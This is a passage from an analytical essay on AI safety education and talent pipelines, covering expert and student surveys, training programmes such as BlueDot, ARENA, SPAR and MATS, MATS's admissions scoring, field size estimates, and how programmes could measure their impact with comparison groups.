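Respondents who knew the safety concepts tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the others. Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

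If that were right, teaching the concepts should make experts more concerned. But the link could also arise because people who already worry about AI read more about its dangers, or because of how the survey found its respondents. For example, a survey of 100 people might include 10 safety researchers, all of whom know a concept and none of whom thinks we can always turn AI off. Of the other 90, 15 know the concept, and the share who think we can always turn AI off is 40 per cent whether or not they know it. Among everyone surveyed, 6 of the 25 who know the concept (24 per cent) hold that view, compared with 30 of the 75 who don't (40 per cent), even though learning the concept changed nobody's mind.

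The actual figure of 15 per cent also comes from very few people. If everyone answered, about 26 respondents were familiar with scalable oversight, and about four of them thought we could always turn AI off. Experts with a strong interest in AI safety, for or against, may have been more willing to reply.

Field ran a more direct test of the effect of new information. Respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading one of four passages, assigned at random. Three passages warned about the dangers of technology. They were by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI misuse that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

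The experiment doesn't show that teaching fails, because each passage took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people, about 22 per passage, reached the last part of the survey. But it is evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the argument once. Some participants had specific objections, for example that one passage extrapolated naively from a graph. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, knows the arguments for catastrophic risk well and still puts the probability at effectively zero.

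Teachers should therefore be wary of measuring a course's success by how alarmed its students are. A student may finish less worried about losing control of AI and still have learned what an engineer needs, if they can explain why they are less worried and can find a false approval in a refund agent.

### What students think

Students worry about AI too, often about their own jobs. The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) covered 326 Harvard undergraduates. Half worried that AI would harm their job prospects, and half that it would increase economic inequality. Forty per cent thought the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority as urgent as pandemics and nuclear war. Unemployment was by far the most common concern in the earlier survey of Japanese students.

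More than half of the Harvard students wanted more classes on the future effects of AI, which suggests there was demand for safety teaching well before the break-ins of 2026. But Harvard students' answers are weak evidence about what students at a large online university want. The survey is also more than two years old, and students' views may have changed as AI has become more capable and first jobs harder to find.

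### How many graduates take a safety course

No survey appears to count the graduates who have taken an AI safety course, but a generous estimate for the United States is about 3 per cent of those with degrees related to AI software. This assumes that 100 universities each teach a class of 70 students a year, about the size of Harvard's, and that every place goes to a student on a relevant bachelor's or master's degree. The classes would then reach 7,000 of about 216,000 graduates. The true share is probably lower, since many universities have no such course and some places go to doctoral students or people from other subjects.

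Far more students will have had a single lesson on AI ethics or safety. The embedded modules at Northeastern reached classes with 416 students in one term, but they covered values and bias and would not have taught students how to stop a prompt injection.

Adding more elective courses would be a slow way to reach the remaining 97 per cent. Georgia Tech alone awarded 3,394 master's degrees related to AI software in 2024, and a class of 70 would have to run 49 times to teach that many students. A lab session like Brown's, inside a programming course that students already take, could reach many more students with far less new teaching.

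## How students enter AI safety work

A lab session on prompt injection may be enough safety training for someone who will build refund agents, but a student who wants to work on AI safety full time needs far more practice. Few universities offer a degree that provides it, so non-profits and AI companies run courses and research programmes, most of them free to participants. Career advice often presents these as successive steps towards a job.

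### From a campus group to a fellowship

A student who joins a university AI safety group might spend about eight weeks reading a few articles a week and discussing them with other students. Volunteers run the sessions, and grants often pay for the food. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative reported that at least 15 of its members found AI safety roles in 2025–26, which it called an outlier year. It advises other groups to look deliberately for promising members and invest heavily in them, so a campus group may be selecting future researchers as well as teaching beginners.

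In the new year Leila takes a free online course from BlueDot Impact, a London non-profit. It involves roughly 25 to 30 hours of reading and small-group discussion, spread over five or six weeks or packed into one. She learns the main arguments about AI risk and the main research areas. BlueDot admits far more people than the later stages can.

A student who still can't run an experiment can apply to a technical bootcamp in the summer. ML4Good runs residential camps of a little over a week and covers food and accommodation. ARENA lasts about five weeks in London and goes deeper, with participants building a transformer, studying what happens inside it, training agents with reinforcement learning, writing evaluations and finishing with a project. ARENA also pays for travel and housing, but it has only a few dozen places per round. Rejected applicants can work through the same exercises online.

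That autumn Leila tries research through SPAR, a remote, part-time programme that lasts about three months. Mentors propose the projects, and SPAR listed 137 of them for spring 2026. For one project, two Berkeley researchers wanted help building a "neural circuit breaker" that would detect signs of deception inside a model and stop the model before it acted. SPAR has been able to accept about 300 people in a single round, partly because it pays no stipend. AI Safety Camp is similar, with small online teams that each work under a research lead.

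In January 2028 Leila applies for a fellowship, the first stage that would support her while she works full time. The best-known fellowship is MATS, whose summer 2026 programme ran for 12 weeks in Berkeley, London or remotely. MATS offered each fellow $15,000, another $12,000 for computing, and housing, meals and travel. It expected about three-quarters of them to continue for another 6 to 12 months. MATS has since moved to three rounds a year and shortened the autumn 2026 round to 10 weeks, paying $5,000 a month. If Leila gets in and stays for the extension, she could be looking for her first job in 2029, more than two years after her first campus meeting.

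Stipends and computing for 120 summer fellows cost about $3.2 million, not counting housing or staff. Donors pay these costs, and MATS lists Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy as essential donors. Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, so its view of which risks matter can affect what students learn at several stages.

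GovAI runs a three-month fellowship for people who want to research AI governance. GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025) says the fellowship takes both early-career people and established professionals who are new to the field. Anthropic also runs a fellowship, which began as six months of full-time research for 10 to 15 people, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Fellows Program*.

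Almost all programmes at this level are hard to get into. Many accept between 1 and 5 per cent of applicants, and an AI safety policy fellowship in Washington drew 3,700 applications, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026). But most of the programmes listed in Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) require neither a PhD nor earlier publications in machine learning. Larkin warns that application windows are short, and that many winter programmes had closed by October.

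### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

MATS has published an unusually frank analysis of its own admissions. In earlier rounds, each "stream", a mentor or team of mentors with a research topic, reviewed its own applicants. For summer 2026 MATS screened everyone centrally first. A language model rejected people who clearly fell below a minimum standard. A language model then scored the rest against written criteria, and the highest scorers went on to the streams, which tested, interviewed and ranked them. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these numbers:

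| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the streams | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a test or interview, or a ranking | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS says the last stage takes roughly the top 600 people by score, but 804 reached it, partly because some qualified in other ways, such as a very good result on a coding test.

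Most applicants chose the empirical track, which involves running experiments on models. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* gives the formula for that track:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical execution score is itself a weighted average of machine learning engineering (0.50), software engineering (0.30) and mathematics (0.20). MATS also multiplies the research skills score by 1.0 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the chosen streams, 0.85 if it is in a neighbouring area and 0.60 if it is distant.

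Suppose Leila has studied how image classifiers fail and now wants to work on jailbreaks, which counts as neighbouring experience. On an illustrative scale of 0 to 100, she gets 80 for research, 60 for machine learning engineering, 90 for software engineering, 70 for mathematics and 70 for soft skills. Her score is:

- Research skills: 0.85 × 80 = 68
- Technical execution: 0.50 × 60 + 0.30 × 90 + 0.20 × 70 = 71
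- Total: 0.50 × 68 + 0.35 × 71 + 0.15 × 70 = 69.35

With directly relevant research, she would have scored 75.35. To gain those six points through engineering, she would have to raise her machine learning engineering score from 60 to about 94. A student in her position would do better to choose a SPAR project close to the stream she wants than to spend another term improving her coding.

Among empirical MATS applicants who reached the streams, a randomly chosen applicant whom a stream ranked would have a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one 68 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The figure for all empirical applicants is 82 per cent, but this overstates how well the score predicts ranking, because most people with low scores never reached the streams and so could not be ranked.

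Predicting who will do good research is even harder. In three earlier rounds, according to MATS (2026), information from the applications explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who was admitted, but had almost no relationship with the ratings of those admitted. Nearly everyone admitted could code well, so the test had few differences to measure, and the result doesn't prove that coding is useless. MATS still recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it.

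Selectors who know an applicant's work firsthand can overrule a low score. Fourteen applicants had failed the central scoring but had trained with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who runs his own selection process. Eight of them still received a ranking, mostly through that process. Fourteen people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and Nanda may value skills that the formula underweights.

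MATS found that, of the kinds of reference applicants supply, one from an AI safety organisation was the strongest sign of success in selection. Newcomers may not have one. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) lists as referees a manager at an insurance company where yeedrag had done red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail) and a professor with whom yeedrag had written a conference paper outside AI safety.

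MATS advertised that its autumn application form would take one to two hours, but applicants who get further also face tests and interviews. If Leila spent 20 hours on the whole process and valued her time at $20 an hour, applying would cost her $400. With a 5.7 per cent chance of success, applying is worthwhile if a place would be worth at least about $7,000 more to her than her next-best option for the summer. In practice the threshold is lower, because most unsuccessful applicants drop out before the tests and interviews.

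### Does earlier safety experience help?

MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* found almost no sign that having done more kinds of AI safety activity improves an applicant's chances at MATS. Applicants ticked the kinds they had done, such as a structured course or a research programme. An applicant whom a stream ranked had ticked more boxes than an unranked one only 52.5 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Years spent on AI safety predicted ranking slightly better, at 59.7 per cent, but only 1,235 people gave a usable answer.

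A different question, which asked applicants to put AI risks in order, predicted more. MATS scored how closely each answer matched a reference order. Streams ranked 3.8 per cent of applicants in the lowest-scoring fifth and 15.1 per cent in the highest. MATS calls the question a cheap and effective screen for whether people are working on AI safety for the right reasons. But applicants also score higher for agreeing with MATS. They could lose points for an unusual conclusion reached through careful thought, or gain points by repeating the usual view absorbed from a campus group.

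The courses may still teach something despite the weak result for past activities. Ticking a box shows only that someone took part. The details were also unreliable because of a fault in the form, where ticking "research program" opened the questions about courses and vice versa. If ARENA taught Leila to run good experiments, the benefit should appear in her research and engineering scores. People with little experience may also take more courses because they need them, which would hide any benefit. MATS suggests instead asking applicants what they have built or published.

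### Many fellows skip the earlier steps

Few fellows seem to move through the programmes in order. Of 647 current and former members of nine advanced fellowships, 139 (21.5 per cent) had done at least one other. Eighty had done one beforehand and 72 afterwards, so at least 13 had done both. At MATS, 33 of 218 people had done an earlier programme, most often SPAR, AI Safety Camp or ARENA.

These figures probably miss some movement between fellowships. They come from people's profiles, which may leave out part-time programmes, and some of the 647 were still in their fellowship and hadn't had time for another. Even so, most fellows apparently hadn't done an earlier fellowship. Their routes can vary widely. *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*, from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, England, includes an Oxford mathematics undergraduate who had already done research with Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit,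 and a former machine learning engineer who had taken a BlueDot course.

More than a tenth of the 647 fellows did another fellowship afterwards. This could be wasteful, since the same people take scarce places twice, or six months of training may suit some people better than three. The data don't show whether a student did a second fellowship because they needed more practice or because they couldn't find a job.

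The choice of fellowship also affects what a student becomes good at. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) collects the projects and mentor streams advertised by MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and labels them by research theme. Garg usefully treats each project as a bet by senior researchers on what the next generation should know, though projects also reflect which mentors had time to offer one. Of the 126 people with MATS offers, 107 had selected the empirical track and 17 had selected policy and strategy. Applicants could select several tracks, so the groups overlap.

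### More fellows than the field can easily absorb

The most detailed public count puts the AI safety field at about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in September 2025. About 600 of the 1,100 did technical work, and the other 500 worked on governance, policy or advocacy. The count adds up the estimated full-time-equivalent staff of organisations that focus on AI safety.

That rule leaves out anyone who does safety research in an ordinary university department or under another name. Many Chinese groups are missing too. The list gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley 10 technical staff, but someone who works there estimated 18. The list also overcounts in places. It includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40, and some of the institutes on it spend much of their time on broader AI ethics. The total is probably too low, but nobody has shown by how much.

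No equally detailed count seems to have followed. In April 2026, organisers of two training programmes said the field had a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles, but they didn't publish a list. Publication counts also suggest a small field that is growing fast. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* calls safety "a drop in the bucket" of AI research and finds that American universities and companies lead the field.

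An estimate from spring 2026 put the number of people finishing research fellowships that year at 2,000 to 2,500. If the field of 1,100 people kept growing at its average rate since 2022, about 40 per cent a year, it would add 440 jobs in the following year, or one for every five fellows. If the field were actually twice as large, it would add one job for every two or three fellows. Some fellows will return to their degrees and others will do a second fellowship, so they won't all apply at once. This comparison doesn't show whether the programmes bring new people into the field or how reliable their alumni figures are.

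Organisations nevertheless say they are short of people. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that the shortage is mainly of senior researchers who can supervise others. Suppose 100 senior researchers can each supervise three juniors, and a junior needs two years before working alone. The field can then take on 150 new juniors a year, however many people apply. More money could pay for more salaries immediately, but the number of supervisors wouldn't grow until some of those juniors became senior.

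Supervisors are scarce, so organisations hire only people who need little supervision. They also rely heavily on recommendations from trusted people who have worked with the candidate, because a bad hire would take up time they don't have. This helps fellows, whose mentors can vouch for them, and hurts equally able students who don't know anyone in the field. Fellowships also compete for the same supervisors. MATS uses about 100 mentors for each group of roughly 120 fellows.

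AI may make it harder for students to enter the field. As in the wider job market, MATS's interviewees found experienced engineers better at supervising coding agents, and they expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. They want people with judgement instead, such as knowing which experiment is worth running, but people usually develop that judgement by doing the kind of junior work that is disappearing.

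Hiring research managers can stretch the supply of mentors. MATS's *Research Manager* describes a job that involves talking to fellows and mentors, giving feedback on papers and making sure each project has a workable plan. Good managers don't have to be outstanding researchers, but they are also hard to find. A commenter on *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* pointed out that in April 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team called managers its most important hire and expected a lack of them to limit its growth. However, almost all the training is for research. There were about seven fellowships for other roles in 2026, with room for around 300 people.

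Much of the evidence for a shortage comes from organisations that run training programmes and ask donors to fund them, so the claim deserves some caution. MATS calls its own study a synthesis of impressions. It found that some large organisations could supervise more people but couldn't get permission to hire them. Many fellowships also accept fewer people than they have places for, which suggests that a lack of mentors isn't the only limit. Their selectors may be too cautious, given how poorly applications predict performance.

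### The doctoral route

A PhD is the traditional way to learn to lead research, the skill employers say is scarcest. A doctoral student usually spends four to six years with one supervisor, and in the United States a grant or teaching job normally covers tuition and a modest salary. Companies sometimes fund students too. UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* (2026) reports that the firm Mace AI is funding a doctoral student at the University of Virginia to work on interpretability and safety.

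Students combine the two routes in either order. ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* lists one fellow who finished a PhD in theoretical computer science at Toronto, then did SPAR and ARENA before the fellowship. Others use a fellowship to prepare for a doctorate. MATS found that 22 per cent of the fellows in its 2024 extension were pursuing a PhD by December 2024.

If Leila starts a PhD in 2029, she will finish between 2033 and 2035. She would have far more time than a MATS fellow to choose her own questions, and she could become a professor and teach the safety courses that most universities lack. But her first research topic might be obsolete by then, and someone who expects the most important decisions about AI to be made within a few years would see the delay as a serious drawback. She could reduce the risk by choosing a supervisor who already works on AI safety and taking a fellowship during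 a summer of the degree. The fellowship would also give her a second person who could vouch for her work.

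## Whether fellowships and courses add people to AI safety

MATS told applicants for its summer 2026 fellowship that about 80 per cent of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, and that around 10 per cent had co-founded AI safety start-ups. In its next fellowship notice, MATS limited both figures to people who had finished before 2025. Students use such numbers to decide where to apply, and donors use them to decide what to fund. But MATS selects capable people who are already interested in AI safety, so many of them might have found such work without the fellowship. No fellowship has published a study that shows how many of its fellows would have done so.

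### What alumni surveys show

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 49 per cent had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control, and another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. The total of 78 per cent is close to the advertised figure. The two groups' situations can be very different, though, since an independent researcher may be living on a short grant. One respondent found that too stressful to continue.

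The 72 respondents were 46 per cent of the alumni, so about 85 people didn't reply. If none of them worked on safety, the share of all alumni working on it would be 36 per cent, and if all of them did, it would be 90 per cent. MATS said it was also looking up where each person worked, so its later figure of 80 per cent may have a better basis, but it doesn't explain the method in its notices.

In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay also estimated that about 80 per cent of the 647 current and former fellows described in the last section, from nine programmes, were working in AI safety. Clay extracted the data with AI tools, judged by eye whether each person worked in AI safety, and calls the result "directional". The data cover only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have left the field have less reason to do so.

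In MATS's 2024 survey, 78 per cent of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Combining the two answers is misleading, because someone who is fairly sure they would have published anyway can still honestly choose "possibly". Thirty per cent of alumni would have taken part without any stipend. They may have been committed enough to enter the field anyway, or they may have expected the training to be worth forgoing a summer's pay.

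A second survey, in 2025, drew 123 replies. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. The tables cover 106 of the respondents. They credited MATS with the following:

| What MATS gave them | Respondents |
|---|---|
| More research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
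| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from staff | 13 |
| Something else | 6 |

MATS's written summary ranks connections and résumés above skill, but in the table skill leads by two people. The order matters less than the difference between these benefits, because better skills let a researcher do more for the field, while a stronger résumé may only help her win a job that another good candidate would otherwise have gotten.

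This survey's employment figures are harder to trust. Of 18 respondents from one round, 94 per cent are listed as working at an AI safety organisation and 100 per cent at a frontier lab. A person on a lab's safety team could count as both, but it is hard to believe that almost all the respondents were on such teams.

Publication counts don't settle whether fellowships add people to AI safety either. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, 26 of 42 fellows from one round had published something, compared with 12 of 87 from a later round, but the earlier fellows had about two years to publish and the later ones about six months.

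### Seventeen programmes and no comparison group

Other programmes publish less than MATS does. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 of them, including MATS, ARENA, SPAR, BlueDot Impact, AI Safety Camp and Anthropic's fellowship. Thomas-Walters specialises in evaluation and was new to AI safety. She used AI to search for each programme's claims, then checked every figure against the original page. The results were as follows:

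| What the programme had published | Programmes, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Any comparison group, including rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before the programme ran | 0 |
| The response rate for its alumni survey | 2 |
| Caveats beside its main figure | 2 |
| The full cost of each outcome | 1 |

BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, reported that a quarter of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", without defining an impactful role or giving the number of graduates. LASR Labs, which runs a research programme, said that 90 per cent of its alumni work in safety or security, but gave this figure only in recruitment posts. Kairos, the non-profit that runs SPAR, raised $50 million after finding around 80 people in full-time safety roles in what it called a "shallow retrospective". Kairos believes that it was the main route into the field for a very large fraction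 of them. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many people took part, and SPAR alone now expects to accept well over 500 in a round.

None of this shows that the programmes fail. Most are small and short, and few employ anyone trained in evaluation. Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's leaders, replied to Thomas-Walters that the funder Coefficient Giving had done several detailed, unpublished investigations of MATS's impact. The investigations may be good, but applicants and other donors can't check them.

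ML4Good, which wasn't among the 17, responded to the audit by publishing its own impact assessment, which it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment gives a response rate, the full cost of each outcome and an estimate for alumni who didn't reply. ML4Good chose its outcome measures after running the camps but before surveying alumni. It had no comparison group but said it would aim to follow rejected applicants from its next camp.

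Programmes for students in other fields have collected better evidence. Malengo, a charity that helps young Ugandans study in Germany, has early results from a randomised trial, and 89 per cent of its students answered its September 2025 survey.

### Who would have filled the job

Thomas-Walters counts a job as growth in the field only if the person would not have got the job without the programme and the employer would not have found someone equally good. If Leila, the student from the last section, finishes a fellowship and joins a safety team, her job may meet neither condition. She might have got it a few months later anyway, and the runner-up might have done it just as well.

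Suppose 80 of 100 fellows have safety jobs two years later. If 50 of them would have found one anyway, the fellowship brought in the other 30. If employers would otherwise have filled 20 of those 30 jobs with equally good people, the field has gained 10 people. The fellowship could truthfully advertise an 80 per cent placement rate whether the field gained no one or 80 people.

People in the field disagree about the second condition. A reader of *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* argues that when 300 to 500 people apply for a post, many similarly capable candidates are rejected, and some eventually leave for other work. But Hazell (2025), a funder, says in *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* that important institutions "ruthlessly compete" for a small pool of qualified people. Both can be right if junior applicants are plentiful and experienced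 ones are scarce, which fits the shortage of supervisors described earlier. In that case, a fellowship adds more by producing one future team leader than by helping several beginners compete for the same post.

Employers, unlike alumni, can say who else would have taken the job. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, who else reached the final round and what they would have done if this candidate had not applied. The only organisation she found doing anything close to this was the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases in which an employer hired someone it had not otherwise been considering.

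A fellowship can also be useful without adding anyone to AI safety. It tests applicants and observes them for months, which saves employers some of the cost of finding good people. Thomas-Walters agrees that this is valuable and would measure it by asking managers what the search would have cost them without the fellowship.

### How many participants were new to the field

AI Safety Camp paid the consultancy Arb Research $10,000 to estimate how many researchers it had produced who would not otherwise have joined the field. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, traced the careers of 101 participants from three online camps. Sixty-seven had written something about AI or AI safety, and 48 had a publication. Only 21 had first published after the camp, not counting their camp project. Excluding people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field left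 8 whose careers had plausibly changed direction, a figure much closer to what a donor needs to know than the 67.

They also surveyed participants from all the camps. Four of the 24 who replied said that the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. That is 17 per cent of the replies, but only 1.6 per cent of all 249 participants if nobody else would have said the same. Holton and Yagudin settled on a range of 5 to 10 per cent. With about 100 participants a year and a budget between $60,000 and $300,000, the cost per new researcher is

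annual budget ÷ (participants × share who become new researchers)

which comes to between $6,000 and $60,000. Holton and Yagudin consider $12,000 to $30,000 most likely. These figures leave out the value of participants' own time.

The assessment has no comparison group either, so the count of 8 depends on judgements about what each person would have done otherwise. Arb's two directors were former participants, which the report discloses, and the camp's organisers could comment on a draft. But Holton had expected virtually everyone to be on the way into AI safety already, and was surprised by the number of clear exceptions.

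BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that 18 of the 342 participants in its introductory course were working on AI safety when the course accepted them, and 123 were doing so about full-time two years later. Of the additional 105, 85 had already said they wanted to work in the field. The other 20 had expressed no such interest, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be working on AI safety without the course. Those 20 are about 6 per cent of the class, which is within the range for AI Safety Camp.

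The agreement is encouraging but could be a coincidence. ChatGPT appeared later in 2022 and drew many people's attention to AI, so some of the 20 might have changed their plans anyway. Some of the 85 might also have given up without the course. Six per cent would be a good result for a cheap introductory course. But a fellowship that gives each person $27,000 in stipend and computing would spend $450,000 on those two items for each new researcher, which would be hard to justify unless it also made the other participants much better or faster.

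### Comparing fellows with people who just missed a place

Fellowships could get a better answer from records they already have. Most of them score applicants and reject those below some cutoff. An applicant who scores 71 is probably much like one who scores 69, but if the cutoff is 70, only the first gets the training. A regression discontinuity design uses this accident. Researchers fit one line to the outcomes of people below the cutoff and another to those above it, then measure the jump between the lines. The equation is

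Y = a + τD + b(S − c) + dD(S − c) + error

Y is 1 if an applicant works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, and 0 otherwise. S is the applicant's score and c is the cutoff. D is 1 for people who got a place and 0 for those who didn't. At the cutoff, a is the share of rejected applicants who end up in safety work. The slope b is how steeply that share rises with the score, and d is how much the slope differs among fellows. The jump, τ, is the effect of a place on a borderline applicant.

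Suppose the cutoff is 70, a is 0.40, τ is 0.15, b is 0.01 and d is 0. If the fellows' average score is 80, then 65 per cent of them would work on safety (0.40 + 0.15 + 0.10). If the rejected applicants' average score is 50, then 20 per cent of them would (0.40 − 0.20). The fellowship could report that its fellows were 45 percentage points more likely to work on safety, but only 15 of those points would come from the fellowship. The other 30 would come from selecting higher-scoring applicants.

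A programme could instead compare all its fellows with all rejected applicants and adjust for differences in degrees and experience. This is riskier because the programme can adjust only for what it has recorded, and ambition is hard to record. *LaLonde (1986) after Nearly Four Decades* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reviews the history of such adjustments. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde tested them against a randomised trial of a job-training scheme and found that they could not reliably reproduce the trial's results. The methods have since improved, but they still work best when the two groups are already similar.

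Applicants who narrowly miss a place are probably much like the weakest of those accepted. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. On average the ratings hardly changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. Selectors could therefore easily rank two applicants half a point apart in the wrong order.

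MATS would have to adapt the design, because mentors still choose among the applicants who pass its central scoring. In summer 2026 the mentors ranked 189 people and MATS made 126 offers, so 63 people passed the same stages but got no offer. Simply comparing these 63 with the lower-ranked fellows would be a good start, though it would still favour the fellows slightly because mentors preferred them.

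The comparison also depends on what near misses do after rejection. Some will enter another fellowship, in which case it measures how much better MATS is than the alternative, not what fellowships achieve in general. Others may become discouraged. In a 2018 study of Dutch research grants that Thomas-Walters recommends as a model, scientists just above the threshold went on to win more than twice as much funding over the next eight years as those just below it, partly because unsuccessful applicants stopped competing. Some of the difference in outcomes at a fellowship's cutoff could likewise come from harm to the people it rejected.

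### How many people a study would need

Suppose 40 per cent of near misses work in AI safety after 18 months and a place raises the share to 55 per cent. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80 per cent power, and accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. In the formula for two equal groups, these choices give the values 0.84 and 1.96:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ (0.55 − 0.40)² ≈ 170

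The study would need about 170 fellows and 170 near misses. With 60 in each group, it would have about a 38 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. Even if the observed gap were 15 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −3 to +33, which is consistent with either no effect or a large benefit. Readers might mistake this result for proof that the fellowship had no effect.

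MATS now takes in three rounds of fellows a year. Three rounds like that of summer 2026 would supply about 189 near misses, enough for the simple comparison. A full regression discontinuity often needs several times as many people, because it must estimate the slopes as well as the jump. Thomas-Walters therefore proposes pooling data from several programmes, which would show whether fellowships work on average but reveal less about any one programme.

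This work would be cheap because the scores are already on file and researchers can find most people's jobs and publications online without a survey. However, applicants gave their details for a selection decision, so programmes would need fresh consent or a documented legal basis to use those details in research. The programmes should also publish their definition of success before anyone looks at the results, so that nobody can choose the most flattering one.

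### Speed, mentors and rare successes

Kidd's main reply to Thomas-Walters is that MATS mostly tries to get talented people into AI safety sooner, including people who would have arrived anyway. He made the same argument before the audit, in a 2024 response to Holton and Yagudin. If MATS brought 120 fellows into the field six months earlier, the field would gain 60 years of work. That work would matter most if time is short, as Kidd believes.

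But measuring whether a fellowship speeds people up also requires a comparison group. In the 2024 survey, 10 per cent of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent said by one to six months. They had to guess when they would have published without MATS. Thomas-Walters points out that a study could compare how long fellows and applicants who narrowly missed selection take to get their first safety job. The study should check more than once, because applicants who catch up after three years would look permanently lost to the field at 18 months.

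Kidd also objected to a commenter's proposal that MATS choose one round of fellows by lottery from its best applicants. Mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and he fears that the best mentors would leave, or waste scarce hours, if MATS assigned them weaker fellows. This is a serious objection to a lottery, but it doesn't apply to a study of past applicants, whom mentors have already chosen or rejected. His concern that important results take 6 to 18 months to appear doesn't apply to such a study either, because MATS has been running since 2021 and many of those results already exist.

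The argument that programmes are worthwhile for their rare successes is harder to answer. An ML4Good worker wrote that its camps are mainly for the best three of about 15 participants, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. A study of borderline applicants would not measure the effect on those three. Kidd likewise points to organisations that alumni have founded. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he favours a "hits-based approach", which accepts many failures to get a few large successes.

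Thomas-Walters replies that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. This is persuasive for jobs, since employers compete for such people, but less so for new organisations, which may depend on two founders happening to meet. In a response published by MATS, one alumnus said that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, would not exist without the programme. The founder of Timaeus, another research group, wrote that its research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but that MATS had brought it forward by more than a year.

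Statistics will not settle this soon, because a study would need about 430 people in each group to detect the difference if 10 per cent of fellows and 5 per cent of narrowly rejected applicants founded organisations. Case histories could help in the meantime, especially if someone outside MATS asked the founders when they met, what they had planned before and who else had offered them money.

A study of the admissions cutoff would still help funders with the decision they face most often, which is whether to pay for more places. If fellows who were barely admitted do no better than applicants who were narrowly rejected, expanding from 60 places to 70 probably adds little, even if the top three fellows are brilliant.

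### Alumni who make AI more capable

Safety training also teaches people to train and test advanced models, and frontier labs can use those skills to make their models more powerful. Someone who thinks faster progress makes AI more dangerous would have to subtract alumni who do this work from the total. Holton and Yagudin left this out by assuming that the camp had no negative effects on its participants or the field.

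Clay estimated that 4.5 per cent of the fellows in the dataset, about 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Clay made the estimate quickly, in reply to a question, and it doesn't show what the 30 did, so they could include lawyers and policy advisers, who don't train models. The nine programmes include fellowships in governance and journalism, whose alumni are less likely to build AI, so the share could be higher among technical fellows. If all 30 had come from MATS, they would be about 14 per cent of its 218 people in the data.

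MATS's 2024 alumni survey reported that one person out of 72, or 1.4 per cent, was working on AI capabilities. MATS had first published 7 per cent, then removed two people who had not finished the programme in the period covered and two who had answered too late. Three alumni from the period covered had chosen the capabilities label. Two worked on pretraining at Anthropic, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and one of them also worked on alignment. The third worked on start-ups meant to improve AI safety. Because the figure depends on a few people and a vague label, it can change a lot.

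MATS's recruitment notices don't separate the two kinds of work. In one, MATS reports more than 200 alumni at employers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, a government institute and several non-profits, but gives no breakdown. Even job titles wouldn't fully settle the matter because, as Kidd notes, people in the field seriously disagree about whether training models on human feedback, which began partly as safety research, has made AI safer or more dangerous.

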